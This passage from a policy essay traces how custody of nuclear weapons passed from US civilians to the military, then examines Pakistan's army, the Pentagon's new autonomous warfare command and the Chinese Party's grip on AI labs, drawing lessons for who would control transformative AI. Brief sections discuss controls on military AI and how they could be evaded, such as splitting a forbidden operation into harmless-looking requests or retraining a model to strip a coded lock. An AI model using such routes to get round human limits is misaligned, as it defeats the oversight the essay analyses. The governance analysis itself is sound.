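| 1967 | About 32,000 (planned) | All finished weapons |

Eisenhower was slower to transfer the largest weapons to the military. In August 1955 he decided that those above 600 kilotons, forty times the yield of the Hiroshima bomb, would stay in AEC custody even on military bases. The AEC therefore had to post civilian custodians to bomber bases and to ships at sea. Defense Secretary Charles Wilson complained that a civilian aboard a warship, however well disguised, might reveal to an enemy what the ship was carrying.

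In 1956 the AEC began appointing base commanders and ships' captains as its custodians, so military officers held the bombs on behalf of the civilian agency that was supposed to keep them out of military hands. Eisenhower ended this arrangement in February 1959 and gave the Defense Department custody of all the weapons at its bases.

By 1966 the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) was due to keep custody of only about 1,800 weapons. Its chairman, Glenn Seaborg, proposed transferring them to the military because holding so few served no practical purpose. The change would eliminate 36 jobs and save $293,000 a year. President Johnson ordered the transfer in February 1967.

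### Why civilian custody gave way

The most important reason for the shift to military custody was speed. As the Soviet Union acquired bombers and then missiles that could reach the United States, the time for a decision fell from hours to minutes. A practice alert in June 1955 revealed potentially serious delays in the procedure for transferring weapons from the AEC to the military. The next year Eisenhower made the transfer automatic whenever one of several senior commanders declared a defense emergency.

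Distance made any delay worse. Commanders planned to use most of their weapons within the first few days of a war, so a bomb in New Mexico was of little use to a squadron in England.

New designs then made the compromise unworkable. In "sealed-pit" weapons the nuclear material is permanently inside, so the AEC no longer had a separate capsule to keep. Missiles kept ready in silos or submarines also need their complete warheads installed.

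The civilian custodians depended on the military, which they were supposed to check. Under a 1955 agreement they relied mainly on military communications, so an instruction to withhold a weapon would probably have reached them over a military line.

President and the Bomb attributes the change to technology and the Soviet threat, and finds that later presidents were no more willing to give up control over the use of the weapons. That is probably right about their intentions, but the changes accumulated. In 1954 Representative Chet Holifield and a colleague warned that the military would steadily seek more control as atomic weapons became a normal part of its plans. By 1960 Holifield was complaining of a "gradual step-by-step surrender". Each step had a sensible military justification, and Congress never held a single debate on whether to abandon the principle of 1946.

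### The inspection of 1960

American weapons in Europe also raised the question of whether allies could get hold of them. In 1957 NATO agreed to keep stocks of American warheads in Europe for allied forces to use in a war. US law forbade foreign governments to possess American nuclear weapons, so American custodians guarded the warheads. But in January 1960 NATO's supreme commander in Europe decided to put some allied aircraft on alert with American bombs already attached. Two aircraft in a squadron could be on fifteen minutes' notice.

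The Pentagon maintained that it still had custody, because an ally would need to commit "an act of force" to take a weapon. Senator Clinton Anderson, who chaired the Joint Committee, thought loading a bomb onto an allied aircraft already amounted to joint custody. Holifield was willing to accept the arrangement while the aircraft was on the ground but thought American custody ended once it took off.

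In November and December 1960 Holifield led a group from the committee on a tour of NATO bases. They reported that the State and Defense departments had failed to follow the intent of the law. The Pentagon had not told the committee about the alert until it was in effect. The American commander in Paris was relying on commercial telephone lines to control warheads in Italy and elsewhere, according to a 1965 newspaper report, *N.A.T.O. Allies Have Nuclear Warheads*.

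The group recommended putting electronic locks on every nuclear weapon in NATO Europe. At a later hearing of the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, Holifield recalled that two scientific consultants, Harold Agnew and John Foster, had begun looking into such locks for the committee in 1960.

### What replaced civilian custody

The lock became known as a permissive action link. Bellovin (2004) describes it as a cryptographic combination lock that was originally meant to guard against allies, and that also guards against enemies, terrorists and rogue American troops. The weapon will not arm without the right code. Its crew has to get that code from a higher headquarters, so they cannot arm the weapon on their own even when it is on the runway.

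The Joint Chiefs of Staff objected that no single device could increase both safety and readiness. President Kennedy sided with the committee and halted the dispersal of weapons to NATO allies until plans for the locks were under way. The National Security Archive, which publishes declassified documents, reports that the government wanted the locks in case an ally seized a weapon or a "psychotic" tried to fire one. In the White House's *National Security Action Memorandum No. 160* (1962), issued that June, Kennedy ordered locks for all nuclear weapons in NATO commands, including those for American forces.

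The Joint Chiefs were right to be concerned, since a weapon whose code never arrives is as useless as one in a distant vault. But the locks reduced readiness much less than civilian custody had, because a code can be sent faster than a nuclear capsule can be transported.

The two-person rule protects against one disloyal or unstable person. Nobody may be alone with a nuclear weapon, and the second person has to know enough to notice an improper action. A similar rule requires two officers to act together to launch a missile. The Thor and Jupiter missiles in Europe had a two-key system that required both an ally and an American custodian.

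President and the Bomb explains that nobody has a formal veto over a president's order to use nuclear weapons, although many people believe that the secretary of defense must approve it. The president's sole authority grew out of the halt that Truman ordered after Nagasaki. The secretary of war had formally approved the first two atomic attacks, but on August 10, 1945, the army chief of staff told Groves not to release another bomb on Japan without the president's express authority. NSC-30 made this the general policy in 1948. Congress did not write it into law, although the White House wrongly told reporters in November 1950 that "by law" only the president could authorize the bomb.

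Eisenhower kept this authority but delegated some of it in advance. In 1956 he gave permission to use nuclear weapons in the air defense of the United States. His broader guidelines of May 1957 became the basis for detailed instructions to commanders in late 1959, according to William Burr, who published the guidelines. Top commanders could respond with nuclear weapons if nobody could reach the president and Soviet forces had either attacked major American forces in Europe or launched missiles at the United States. The National Security Archive published the first documentary proof of this delegation in *First Documented Evidence That U.S. Presidents Predelegated Nuclear Weapons Release Authority* (1998).

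Advance delegation meant an enemy could not prevent retaliation by killing the president. But it also left a few officers, who already had the weapons, to judge whether an emergency met the conditions for using them. These officers far outranked Truman's lieutenant colonel, but he had wanted to keep this kind of judgment out of military hands. Later presidents narrowed these delegations.

### Would the same safeguards work for AI?

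The AEC could keep track of its bombs because each was a single object that was hard to make. An AI model is a file that anyone who has it can easily copy. If a civilian agency sent a model's weights to the Air Force, both would have them, and the agency could never be sure of getting every copy back. When Truman transferred nine bombs, the military got only those nine, but with one copy of a model it could run as many instances as it had chips for. An agency that wanted to limit the military's AI would therefore do better to count the military's chips than its copies of the model.

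A civilian agency could keep an AI model's weights on its own servers and let officers use the model over a network, much as the early bombs were separated into two parts. This would work until the armed forces needed AI on submarines or on drones that had lost their connection. The weights and chips would then have to travel together, like the parts of a sealed-pit weapon, and the agency would face the same pressure the AEC faced in the 1950s.

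AI also depends more on its maker than the bomb did. Bradbury's claim that soldiers could not look after the weapons was out of date by 1950, when the armed forces had about 1,500 trained people doing the work. At the current pace of progress, a military that took a model's weights and broke with the developer would have an outdated system within months. Retraining can also change whose orders a model follows, and bomb maintenance has no equivalent. A developer could therefore keep much of its power after giving up custody. But withholding updates would take time to have an effect, since the old model would keep running. In that time the armed forces might hire the developer's researchers or have the AI do the retraining.

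A bigger difference is how often the military would use AI. No president has ordered a nuclear attack since 1945, so requiring the president's approval does not interfere with everyday operations. An army might use AI millions of times a day for translation, repairs and intelligence, and no president could approve each use. The president would have to delegate most of the authority in advance, which Eisenhower did only for emergencies. Presidential or two-person approval could still apply to a short list of actions, such as disabling another country's nuclear forces or changing the rules in the model's training. The list would be hard to enforce, because someone could divide a forbidden operation into many requests that each looked harmless. Unauthorized use of AI might also go unnoticed for years, unlike an unauthorized nuclear explosion.

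Coded locks would also protect AI less well than they protect nuclear weapons. A model could require a code before carrying out certain orders, which would stop a rogue officer who had access only through a terminal. But an organization able to retrain the model could remove the lock that way.

The US government owned the bomb from the start, and the two parts of the government disputing its custody answered to the same president, so Truman could settle the matter with a letter. Companies, by contrast, own the leading AI models, so a president who wants custody has to buy it, persuade the companies or compel them through law, contracts or threats. A company is also a more independent custodian than the AEC was, because it can take the government to court, while the AEC's commissioners were presidential appointees.

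Putting AI in military data centers would give the armed forces custody of it, but would not automatically give generals control over it. By 1961 the armed forces held nine-tenths of the nuclear weapons, but they still needed the president's direct or delegated authority to use them. However, the experience of the 1950s suggests that fear of a faster rival would lead to repeated requests for more freedom to use AI, each of them reasonable on its own.

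The 1960 inspection is a more hopeful precedent. Legislators with expert advisers and access to the bases examined an arrangement that the Pentagon had been slow to disclose. The locks they recommended became policy within eighteen months. Inspectors of military AI would need similar access, including to records of what people had asked it to do.

Civilian custody, coded locks and the two-person rule kept officers and allies from using nuclear weapons without permission, but none of these safeguards would have stopped a president from ordering an unjustified attack. The officers who would have had to carry out such an order were best placed to stop the attack.

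## Military establishments: Pakistan's army and the Pentagon's plans for AI

If an army holds AI under a president's orders, as the US armed forces have held nuclear weapons, the president controls the AI. In other countries, the generals tolerate an elected government but ignore it on matters they consider their own, so a prime minister commands the weapons only formally. Generals can also overthrow the government and run the country themselves, as Brazil's did from 1964 to 1985.

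Pakistan's army has ruled the country outright several times, and it has controlled the nuclear weapons even under elected governments. Pakistan has no frontier lab, so its army is unlikely to be the first to get transformative AI. But its history shows how soldiers can take over a weapons program that civilians started and still formally command.

### How the army took over the bomb

Pakistan's nuclear weapons program began in the 1970s under a civilian prime minister, Zulfikar Ali Bhutto. Feroz Khan (2019), a former brigadier in the Pakistani army, describes in *Nuclear Command, Control and Communications (NC3)* how control then passed to the army. General Zia-ul-Haq came to power after the army overthrew Bhutto in 1977, and he supervised the program as both president and army chief until he died in 1988. Elected prime ministers then returned, but they had only nominal control over nuclear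 policy. In July 1993 the president and the prime minister both resigned after a power struggle, and the departing president handed all nuclear matters to the army chief. This transfer did not involve a coup, and the army chief kept the authority after voters elected a new government that autumn.

Pakistan's current system of nuclear command dates from 2000, when General Pervez Musharraf, who had seized power the year before, announced a National Command Authority to decide nuclear policy and the use of nuclear weapons. Under elected governments, the prime minister has chaired it. When Feroz Khan described it in 2019, its members were five civilians and five military officers.

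The Strategic Plans Division serves as the authority's secretariat. More than a hundred officers worked there under an army general, handling weapons development, storage, war plans, budgets and arms control. A prime minister had few other people to ask how many warheads were ready. If the authority decided to use a weapon, the division passed the order and the codes to the forces, according to ThePrint, an Indian news site.

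### The amendment of November 2025

Pakistan's 27th constitutional amendment became law on November 13, 2025, five days after the cabinet approved it. It made the army chief, Field Marshal Asim Munir, chief of defense forces as well, which places him above the heads of the navy and air force. Chatham House's *Pakistan's 27th constitutional amendment moves it one step closer to authoritarian rule* (2025) lists his other gains:

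- He has full command of the Strategic Plans Division.
- Removing him takes two-thirds of parliament, while a simple majority can remove a prime minister.
- He has lifetime immunity from prosecution, as the country's only five-star officer.
- His term runs to 2030, so he will be in office for the 2029 election.

The amendment also abolished the post of chairman of the joint chiefs, which The Wire's *How the 27th Amendment Shifts Pakistan Army's Military Control Over Nuclear Weapons* describes as a nominal check on the army. The commander of the National Strategic Command, a new post reserved for army generals, now manages the nuclear forces. The prime minister appoints the commander on the army chief's recommendation, and nobody can challenge the appointment in court. General Aamer Raza became the first commander in July 2026, according to The Express Tribune's *PM promotes Gen Aamer Raza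 to four-star rank* (2026).

Defenders of the change think critics exaggerate it. An article in Asia Times points out that the prime minister still chairs the National Command Authority and that the constitution still gives the federal government command of the armed forces. A commentary from South Asian Voices argues that a single chain of command makes accidental escalation less likely. It also argues in favor of a new rocket force with conventional warheads, which would let Pakistan strike deep into India without using nuclear weapons.

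The reform may well make the arsenal safer, and the army dominated nuclear policy before it. But the prime minister's chairmanship is weak evidence of civilian control. A better test is who would win a dispute. A prime minister who wanted to overrule Munir on nuclear weapons would have to send the order through a general whom Munir had recommended and who reports to Munir. Dismissing Munir first would take a larger majority than most Pakistani governments have. Munir would probably win, which makes him the controller of the arsenal.

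### What the army has done with its weapons

Pakistan has about 170 nuclear warheads and could have around 200 by the late 2020s, according to *Pakistan nuclear weapons, 2025* (Kristensen, Korda and colleagues, 2025). It has never used one in war, despite several confrontations with India. The Week's *A year after Operation Sindoor* (2026) recounts that the army's spokesman announced a meeting of the National Command Authority during the February 2019 crisis. The announcement served as a nuclear threat. Akhtar (2026) writes in *Stability under Pressure* that the authority did not meet during the larger conflict of May 2025, despite early reports that it would.

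The army's record in guarding the technology is much worse. The scientist A.Q. Khan, who ran one of the main weapons laboratories, illicitly transferred nuclear materials and expertise to Iran, Libya and North Korea. Feroz Khan blames loose oversight, which he says took Musharraf several years to tighten. As a former officer he may be charitable to the army, but even by his account it was directing the program while one of its leading scientists supplied other countries. Secrecy made this easier, since Pakistan had no public debate about how well its command system worked.

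*How the bomb failed to deliver security in Pakistan* (Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, 2026) argues that the bomb has also helped the army at home by strengthening its claim to be the nation's indispensable guardian, which legitimized its dominant role in strategic decisions. It adds that the weapons have done less to make the public enthusiastic about the army. It also notes that a civilian government decided to test them in 1998, so the army has not decided every nuclear question alone.

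This record of restraint is only a limited guide to AI, because India could retaliate with its own nuclear weapons, and a decisive lead in AI would remove that danger. Nuclear weapons are also useless for governing. An army cannot use them to find dissidents or break a strike, but it could use AI for both. So evidence about how soldiers treat their own citizens has to come from periods when they ruled.

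### How long military regimes last and how they treat people

*Autocratic Breakdown and Regime Transitions* presents data that the political scientists Barbara Geddes, Joseph Wright and Erica Frantz compiled on 280 dictatorships between 1946 and 2010. They count a dictatorship as a military regime only if other officers can restrain the leader. Brazil's military government qualifies because its generals negotiated among themselves over who would be president. Idi Amin of Uganda was also a general, but his regime does not qualify because he had many fellow officers murdered and made decisions alone. They class regimes like his as personalist, along with those of civilian strongmen.

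Military regimes are fragile, with about 13 percent falling in any given year. The median military or personalist regime lasted eight years, compared with 14 for all dictatorships. Party regimes usually lasted much longer. The table combines figures from the data article and from *Military Rule*, a review by the same three scholars (Geddes, Frantz and Wright 2014).

| | Military | Dominant party | Personalist |
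|---|---|---|---|
| Ended by force, including coups | 43% | 64% | Over 80% |
| Gave way to democracy when they ended | Nearly 62% | Under 45% | 36% |
| Leaders exiled, jailed or killed after losing office | Between 37% and 69% | 37% | 69% |

(The review puts forced endings of personalist regimes at more than 90 percent.)

Military regimes fall so often partly because the leader depends on other officers, and anyone who commands a few hundred troops might be able to overthrow him. Officers also tend to care more about keeping the army united than about staying in government. When politics divides them, they can hold an election and return to their barracks with their careers intact, an option a personalist ruler doesn't have.

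Pakistan shows why these data are less reassuring than they sound, since they record when officers gave up the government but not whether they gave up their weapons. Musharraf resigned in 2008, after almost nine years in power, and elected governments followed. But the nuclear command system he had set up stayed in place, and parliament wrote it into law in 2010. Generals with transformative AI could similarly hold a free election, let the winner run the schools and the budget, and keep control of the AI.

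The evidence on repression is mixed. Research by Steven Poe and others, reviewed by Geddes and colleagues, found that governments led by military officers violated human rights more than civilian governments did. Christian Davenport, using a narrower definition of military rule, found that military regimes tortured, killed and imprisoned people about as much as most other dictatorships did, but repressed civil liberties less than personalist rulers did. Military regimes are also more likely than party regimes to end up in civil wars. Jessica Weeks found that military strongmen start more international wars than either juntas or civilian strongmen. The difference between strongmen and juntas suggests that fellow officers can restrain a leader when he cannot ignore them.

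Soldiers have also restrained their leaders. After the 1973 coup in Chile, some regional commanders killed suspected leftists, while others kept to the existing law and treated prisoners humanely. The junta couldn't get the army to carry out repression consistently, so it created a separate security service. In Serbia in 2000, the army was unwilling to shoot protesters, which helped bring down Slobodan Milošević. A general whose AI obeyed every order would not have this problem, and fellow officers would also find it harder to remove him.

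These findings depend heavily on how military rule is defined. Geddes and her colleagues' data set counts 575 years of military rule across all countries from 1946 to 2008, while a rival one, which includes any dictator who ever wore a uniform, counts 1,737. The figures in the table are also raw rates, so they don't show that military rule causes democracy to follow. Armies may tend to seize power in countries where democracy was already more likely.

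### What the Pentagon is building

In its January AI strategy, the Department of War (2026), the administration's name for the Defense Department, calls the military's adoption of AI a race. One of the strategy's projects, Swarm Forge, pairs combat units with technology developers to find new ways of fighting with AI and against it (Shephard Media, *US pledges to become "AI-first warfighting force"*).

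By summer the Pentagon had begun to consolidate its scattered drone programs. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth put nearly all of them under a single manager who reports to his deputy (Breaking Defense, *Hegseth creates autonomy czar to manage almost all drone efforts*, 2026). On September 30 he announced an Autonomous Warfare Command, which would be the military's twelfth combatant command (Peniston, *Hegseth plans 'Autonomous Warfare Command'*, 2026). Combatant commands are the headquarters that direct American forces in operations.

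*Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) reports that, under a one-page memo of November 30, the command is due to begin operating by October 1, 2027, and the Pentagon plans to send President Trump its choice of commander by January 7. Until then, Owen West, a Marine veteran and former energy trader at Goldman Sachs, is running the project with Max Strasiser, a senior enlisted Navy SEAL. Both report directly to Hegseth.

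The Senate would have to confirm the commander, a four-star officer who would take orders from the president through the defense secretary. On paper this is firm civilian control, but Hegseth wants the command to have "service-like authorities". Usually the Army, Navy and other services recruit, train and buy equipment, and a combatant command directs the forces they provide. An organization that did both would have some of the reach of Pakistan's Strategic Plans Division, and civilians would have fewer independent sources of information about its work. *Hegseth, service secretaries discuss 'generational change' of Autonomous Warfare Command* (Myers and Tucker, 2026) reports that each service will set up its own component of the command. Some rival expertise would therefore remain.

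The command's stated purpose is to work on drones and robots, and private companies still build the most capable AI models. The command would therefore direct the use of AI without necessarily holding a model's weights or setting its values. It could still matter a great deal, because advanced AI would already have a large force of autonomous machines to use.

The rules for such weapons are also changing. Pentagon Directive 3000.09 defines an autonomous weapon as one that can "select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator", as CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* explains. A White House memorandum has given the Pentagon 90 days to review and update the directive, according to Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*. Senator Ruben Gallego (2026) has asked whether the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group, which develops these systems,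 has any staff dedicated to preventing civilian harm.

### Should soldiers hold AI?

The best argument for military custody is experience. The US armed forces have guarded thousands of nuclear weapons for decades, and nobody has ever set one off without authorization. They screen their personnel, keep records and can court-martial people who break the rules. The harshest penalties an AI company can usually impose on an employee are dismissal and a lawsuit.

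Soldiers also work under the law of war, which forbids deliberate attacks on civilians, and American troops have a duty to refuse clearly illegal orders. These rules would help if a president ordered an AI system to bomb a city, but less if he ordered it to read his opponents' messages, because the law of war does not cover that. Enforcement can also be weak. American soldiers killed hundreds of villagers at My Lai in Vietnam in 1968, and courts-martial convicted only one man.

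The American military has a tradition of obeying civilians. In April 1951 Truman dismissed General Douglas MacArthur, who had publicly challenged his policy in the Korean War. MacArthur was more popular than the president, but he gave up his command. This is good evidence that American generals would not take control of transformative AI against a president's wishes. But the tradition does not protect against the president, who can use the same obedience for bad ends and replace the officers most likely to object.

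The first argument against military control of transformative AI is that soldiers are trained to use force. In October 1962 the Joint Chiefs of Staff urged President Kennedy to bomb the Soviet missile sites in Cuba and then invade. Kennedy chose a blockade, and the Soviet Union withdrew the missiles. Soviet troops on the island already had nuclear weapons for use against an invasion, which American leaders did not know at the time, so following the Joint Chiefs' advice could have started a nuclear war.

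Still, civilians are not always more cautious, as Navy Secretary Matthews's call for preventive war in 1950 showed.

Officers have to plan for the worst case, which is useful so long as someone else weighs that case against other risks. With AI, such planning would push toward speed, because a planner who assumes a rival is months from a breakthrough will see every safety test as a dangerous delay. Secrecy makes this harder to correct, because outsiders can't check the estimate of the rival's progress or find out which tests the military skipped.

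The armed forces could therefore be reasonable custodians of AI if civilians could inspect the systems as closely as Holifield's group inspected the NATO bases in 1960. Congress could require such inspections, because a new combatant command needs a statute. But under the November memo, if Congress does not act, Hegseth "can delegate available authorities as necessary".

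## The Chinese Communist Party

China's army belongs to the Communist Party rather than the state. The same few Party leaders direct the generals, the ministries and, when they choose to, the AI companies, so a custody dispute like the one in Washington in the 1940s would be very unlikely in Beijing. If China developed transformative AI first, Xi Jinping, who heads the Party, the armed forces and the state, would almost certainly control it.

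### Who decides

The Chinese Communist Party's top leaders agree in private on who will fill its leading posts, and delegates approve the names in formal elections. Every five years, about 2,300 delegates to a Party Congress elect a Central Committee of roughly 200 full members. The committee then elects a general secretary, a Politburo of about two dozen people, and the Politburo Standing Committee, which has seven members and makes the most important decisions.

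After Mao Zedong died in 1976, his successors tried to prevent anyone else from ruling for life. The 1982 constitution limited the president to two five-year terms, and Party leaders later began retiring on a similar schedule. In March 2018 the legislature abolished the limit by 2,958 votes to two. The presidency is largely ceremonial and the Party's top post never had a formal limit, but the vote made clear that Xi Jinping did not plan to leave. He began a third term as general secretary in October 2022, with a Standing Committee made up of his allies.

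Xi also chairs the Central Military Commission, which commands the armed forces and their nuclear weapons. Five of the seven men who sat on it in 2022 have since fallen from power.

| Member in October 2022 | What happened to him |
|---|---|
| Xi Jinping, chairman | Still in office |
| Zhang Youxia, vice chairman | Expelled from the Party, September 2026 |
| He Weidong, vice chairman | Expelled, October 2025 |
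| Li Shangfu, later defense minister | Expelled, June 2024 |
| Liu Zhenli, chief of the joint staff | Expelled, September 2026 |
| Miao Hua, head of political work | Expelled, October 2025 |
| Zhang Shengmin, head of discipline | Promoted to vice chairman, October 2025 |

Zhang Youxia was a close ally of Xi, according to The Straits Times' *China expels two top generals from party and military, alleging disloyalty, corruption* (2026). Xinhua's official account, *Zhang Youxia, Liu Zhenli expelled from CPC, military* (2026), accuses him and Liu Zhenli of forming "self-serving cliques", being disloyal to the Party and taking huge bribes for promotions. Outsiders cannot check these charges. The only general left on the commission made his career investigating other officers.

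The purge reached well beyond the army. *China’s Communist Party pledges tighter discipline ahead of 2027 congress* (Loo, 2026) reports that attendance at the Central Committee's October meeting was the lowest in decades. Chen Gang of the National University of Singapore estimates that the Party has expelled about a fifth of the committee's full members. Chen reads the committee's approval of the latest 33 expulsions as a sign that the whole Party backs Xi, but it could also mean that nobody dared to object. Either way, the commission is in no position to overrule him.

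A Chinese leader can still lose power. Party elders forced out two general secretaries, Hu Yaobang in 1987 and Zhao Ziyang in 1989. But those elders had fought in the revolution and had their own followers in the army, and Xi has been removing the people whose standing comes closest to theirs.

Xi's power is weaker at lower levels of government. Anthony Saich of Harvard told Loo that local officials often "feign compliance" or do nothing, and Xi has complained of "two-faced" officials who praise the central leadership's orders and then ignore them. Foot-dragging by millions of officials is one of the few practical limits on what Xi can do. AI that reliably did what he intended would carry out his orders without stalling, and it could also be used to monitor officials who stall.

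The next Party Congress meets in the second half of 2027, and Loo writes that most observers expect Xi to secure a fourth term. He will be 74 and has no designated heir, as 14ymedio's *Xi prepara su cuarto mandato sin delfín* (2026) points out. The term would run to 2032, so if Cotra is right that AI research parity is a few years away, China's leader then is easier to predict than America's. But nobody has an agreed claim to succeed Xi if he dies in office. Many analysts quoted in the Deccan Herald expect him to put off the succession question until after 2027, and perhaps well beyond. A succession struggle would be far more dangerous if the winner inherited transformative AI, since each faction would have reason to seize the data centers first.

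### How the Party directs companies it does not own

Private entrepreneurs founded most of China's leading AI developers, including DeepSeek, Moonshot (the maker of Kimi) and ByteDance, but the Party has several ways to influence them.

The Party's oldest means of influence over companies is the Party cell. Party rules require a cell in any organization with at least three Party members, and company law requires firms to accommodate it. In state-owned companies, the Party committee discusses major decisions before the board does. Cells in private firms have less say and mostly hold study sessions, but they give the Party a source of information inside the firm.

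The state also buys small stakes that carry special rights. In 2021 a fund backed by the internet regulator bought 1 percent of ByteDance's main Chinese subsidiary, which gave it the right to appoint one of the subsidiary's three directors. A director can see the company's plans and object before it carries them out.

Regulators influence the models more directly. Under rules in force since August 2023, a company must pass a security review and register its model before offering a chatbot to the Chinese public, and the output must uphold "core socialist values". A technical standard first issued in 2024 explains how to test for this. The developer writes at least 2,000 test questions, and at least 90 percent of the model's answers must be acceptable. The model must also refuse at least 95 percent of a set of forbidden questions, but no more than 5 percent of a set of harmless ones.

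This training does not go very deep. CAISI, the US government's center for testing AI models, found that Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking was highly censored in Chinese but relatively uncensored in English, Spanish and Arabic. The developers apparently did little more than train the model to pass the regulator's checks. The 2023 rules also exempt models that a company uses only internally, so they do not cover a lab's most powerful system during the months when the lab is using it internally for AI research.

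China's 2017 National Intelligence Law requires organizations and citizens to assist intelligence work. Some lawyers think Western commentators exaggerate the law, which also requires the agencies to respect people's rights. The wording matters less than the fact that the courts answer to the Party, so a Chinese lab that received an improper demand would have no independent body to appeal to.

Finally, the state controls who can leave the country. Since early 2026, leading AI specialists at private companies such as Alibaba and DeepSeek have needed permission to travel abroad, according to a Bloomberg report summarized in InternetUA's *Побоюються витоку технологій. Влада Китаю обмежує виїзд із країни фахівцям* (2026). By September the requirement extended to the spouses and children of some executives. That month new rules also allowed exit bans on people who endanger "industrial or technological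 security", according to AFP's *China imposes travel curbs to protect 'national security'* (2026). The political scientist Chong Ja Ian told AFP that officials can easily adjust such vague terms.

None of these powers puts a Party official in charge of training a model. The Party has so far relied mainly on prohibitions, and companies still act without the regulator's knowledge. InternetUA also mentions an official inquiry into whether DeepSeek and Moonshot had been passing users' queries to Anthropic's Claude.

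### The sale of Manus

The case of Manus, an AI agent that browses the web and writes reports for its users, shows how far this power to forbid extends. The Chinese start-up Butterfly Effect launched Manus in March 2025 from offices in Beijing and Wuhan. That summer, according to ChinaTechNews' *Facebook parent Meta to unwind US$2 billion Manus AI deal* (2026), the company moved to Singapore and laid off staff in China. In December Meta bought the company for a reported $2 billion and promised that Manus would have no remaining Chinese owners and would stop operating in China.

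In January 2026 the commerce ministry announced a review of whether the sale complied with rules on export controls, technology transfer and outbound investment, according to China Daily's *Manus to continue independent operation after acquisition falls through* (2026). In March officials called the two founders, Xiao Hong and Ji Yichao, to Beijing for meetings. Quartz (2026) cites a Reuters report that the authorities then kept them from leaving the country.

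On April 27 the National Development and Reform Commission, China's top planning agency, prohibited Meta's acquisition of Manus and ordered the parties to cancel it. *China blocks Meta from acquiring AI startup Manus* (Chan, Leung and Chan, 2026) reports that the commission gave no reasons. Meta replied that the deal "complied fully with applicable law". *Meta cuts Manus off from data systems, begins unwinding deal* (Stan, 2026) reports that by June Meta had cut Manus off from its data systems and the founders were looking for $1 billion to buy the company back. In August Manus told users that it would become independent again and delete some of the data they had created since the sale.

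The commission thus undid a completed sale between a company in California and one in Singapore, though it owned no part of either. Both sides had reason to give in, because the founders were in China and Chinese advertisers provide about a tenth of Meta's revenue.

The United States also blocks foreign purchases on security grounds, but in 2014 a federal appeals court ruled that the government had to show Ralls, a Chinese-owned company, the unclassified evidence for such a decision. Chinese law makes the outcome of a security review final.

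The Party has also prevailed over a much larger company than Manus. In October 2020 Jack Ma, who controlled the payments company Ant Group, criticized China's financial regulators in a speech. Days later, regulators stopped Ant's sale of at least $34 billion in shares, which would have been the largest ever, and by early 2023 Ma had given up control of the company. Cotra's scenario of a company that overpowers its own government is therefore harder to imagine in China. A Chinese founder would have to hide the AI's abilities from a state that acts quickly, needs no court order and can detain him.

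### Could China get there first?

Estimates of China's lag vary. Raschka's estimate of 93 days in early December is among the smallest. Epoch AI finds that Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with a range of four to 14. CAISI (2026) put the lag at about eight months when it tested DeepSeek V4 Pro in April. These studies used different tests and models, so their figures don't show that the gap shrank between April and December. Developers also choose which results to publish. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026) reports that even in Moonshot's own comparison, Kimi K3 beat Claude Fable 5 on only 12 of 35 tests and tied or trailed it on the other 23.

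China's shortage of chips is a bigger handicap than its current lag. In 2025 Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on computing power as the Chinese developers MiniMax and Zhipu combined, according to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026). The US restricts sales of its best AI chips to China, and China's chipmakers cannot buy the most advanced manufacturing machines.

Chinese labs got around the restrictions partly by renting Nvidia chips in other countries. A US rule that took effect on November 19, 2026 requires a license for advanced chips in data centers that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, as the law firm Morrison Foerster explains in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) cites unnamed sources who say Moonshot expects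 the time between its major releases to double, to a year or more, if it loses this access entirely. The rule is too new for anyone to know how well officials can enforce it.

Chinese companies can make up some of the difference by copying. One method is distillation, which means training a model on the answers of a better one. In February 2026 Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect 16 million exchanges with Claude. Spies and disloyal employees can take more valuable secrets. In January 2026 a California jury convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, of stealing files about the company's AI chips and data centers to benefit China.

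Theft alone is unlikely to give China a decisive advantage. A Chinese lab that stole an American model's weights would catch up briefly, then fall behind again because it had fewer chips to run copies and train the next version. Theft could make China a second controller, which would matter a lot if it kept the United States from dominating everyone else. It would put China ahead only if the Americans stopped, whether because of an accident, a pause for safety or a war that destroyed their data centers.

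China's chances of taking the lead in AI depend on takeoff speed. If takeoff is fast, the leader will be whoever can run the most AI researchers at the start, and that is very probably an American company. If it is slow, factories and power plants will matter too, and China has more of both. It generates over twice as much electricity as the United States, and in 2024 its factories installed more than half of the world's new industrial robots. A Chinese lead is unlikely in the next two years but quite plausible over ten or fifteen.

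### What the Party has done with its power

The Party has had no organized rival inside China since 1949. Its treatment of its own citizens is better evidence of how it would use unopposed power than its foreign policy is, because other armies constrain it abroad.

By most outside estimates, the authorities in Xinjiang, a region in western China, detained roughly a million Uyghurs and other Muslims in camps from 2017. A computer system combined data from checkpoints, phones and informants to pick out suspects. According to leaked police documents that journalists published in 2019, the system flagged 24,412 people in southern Xinjiang during one week in June 2017, and officials sent 15,683 of them to camps and jailed another 706. The UN human rights office concluded in 2022 that the detentions might amount to crimes against humanity. The Chinese government says the camps were vocational schools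 that fought terrorism, and that all the students had graduated by the end of 2019.

Terrorist attacks that had killed dozens of people explain why the Party acted in Xinjiang, but not why it detained so many people who had committed no crime. In a secret 2014 speech that was later leaked, Xi told officials to show "absolutely no mercy" in the fight against terrorism and separatism. The detentions mostly reflect the Party's values, in particular the belief that the state is entitled to remake people who might one day oppose it. Xinjiang is also the most direct evidence of what Party officials do when software flags people as suspects.

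**Hong Kong.** China promised in a 1984 treaty with Britain that the city would keep its freedoms until 2047. It largely honored the promise for two decades, then imposed a national security law in 2020 after huge and sometimes violent protests. In 2024 a court jailed 45 opposition figures for up to ten years for taking part in an unofficial primary election, most of them as candidates. Hong Kong's economy was nearly a fifth the size of mainland China's in 1997, but less than a thirtieth by 2020. China then had much less to lose by breaking its promise, so its earlier restraint was partly due to circumstance. An agreement about AI would face the same danger if China's lead grew.

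**Censorship and surveillance.** The Party blocks foreign news sites, deletes criticism and jails some of its critics. It has done this whether China was poor or rich, calm or in crisis. Its leaders firmly believe, and have repeatedly said, that open political competition destroyed the Soviet Union. Better AI would make censorship and surveillance cheaper.

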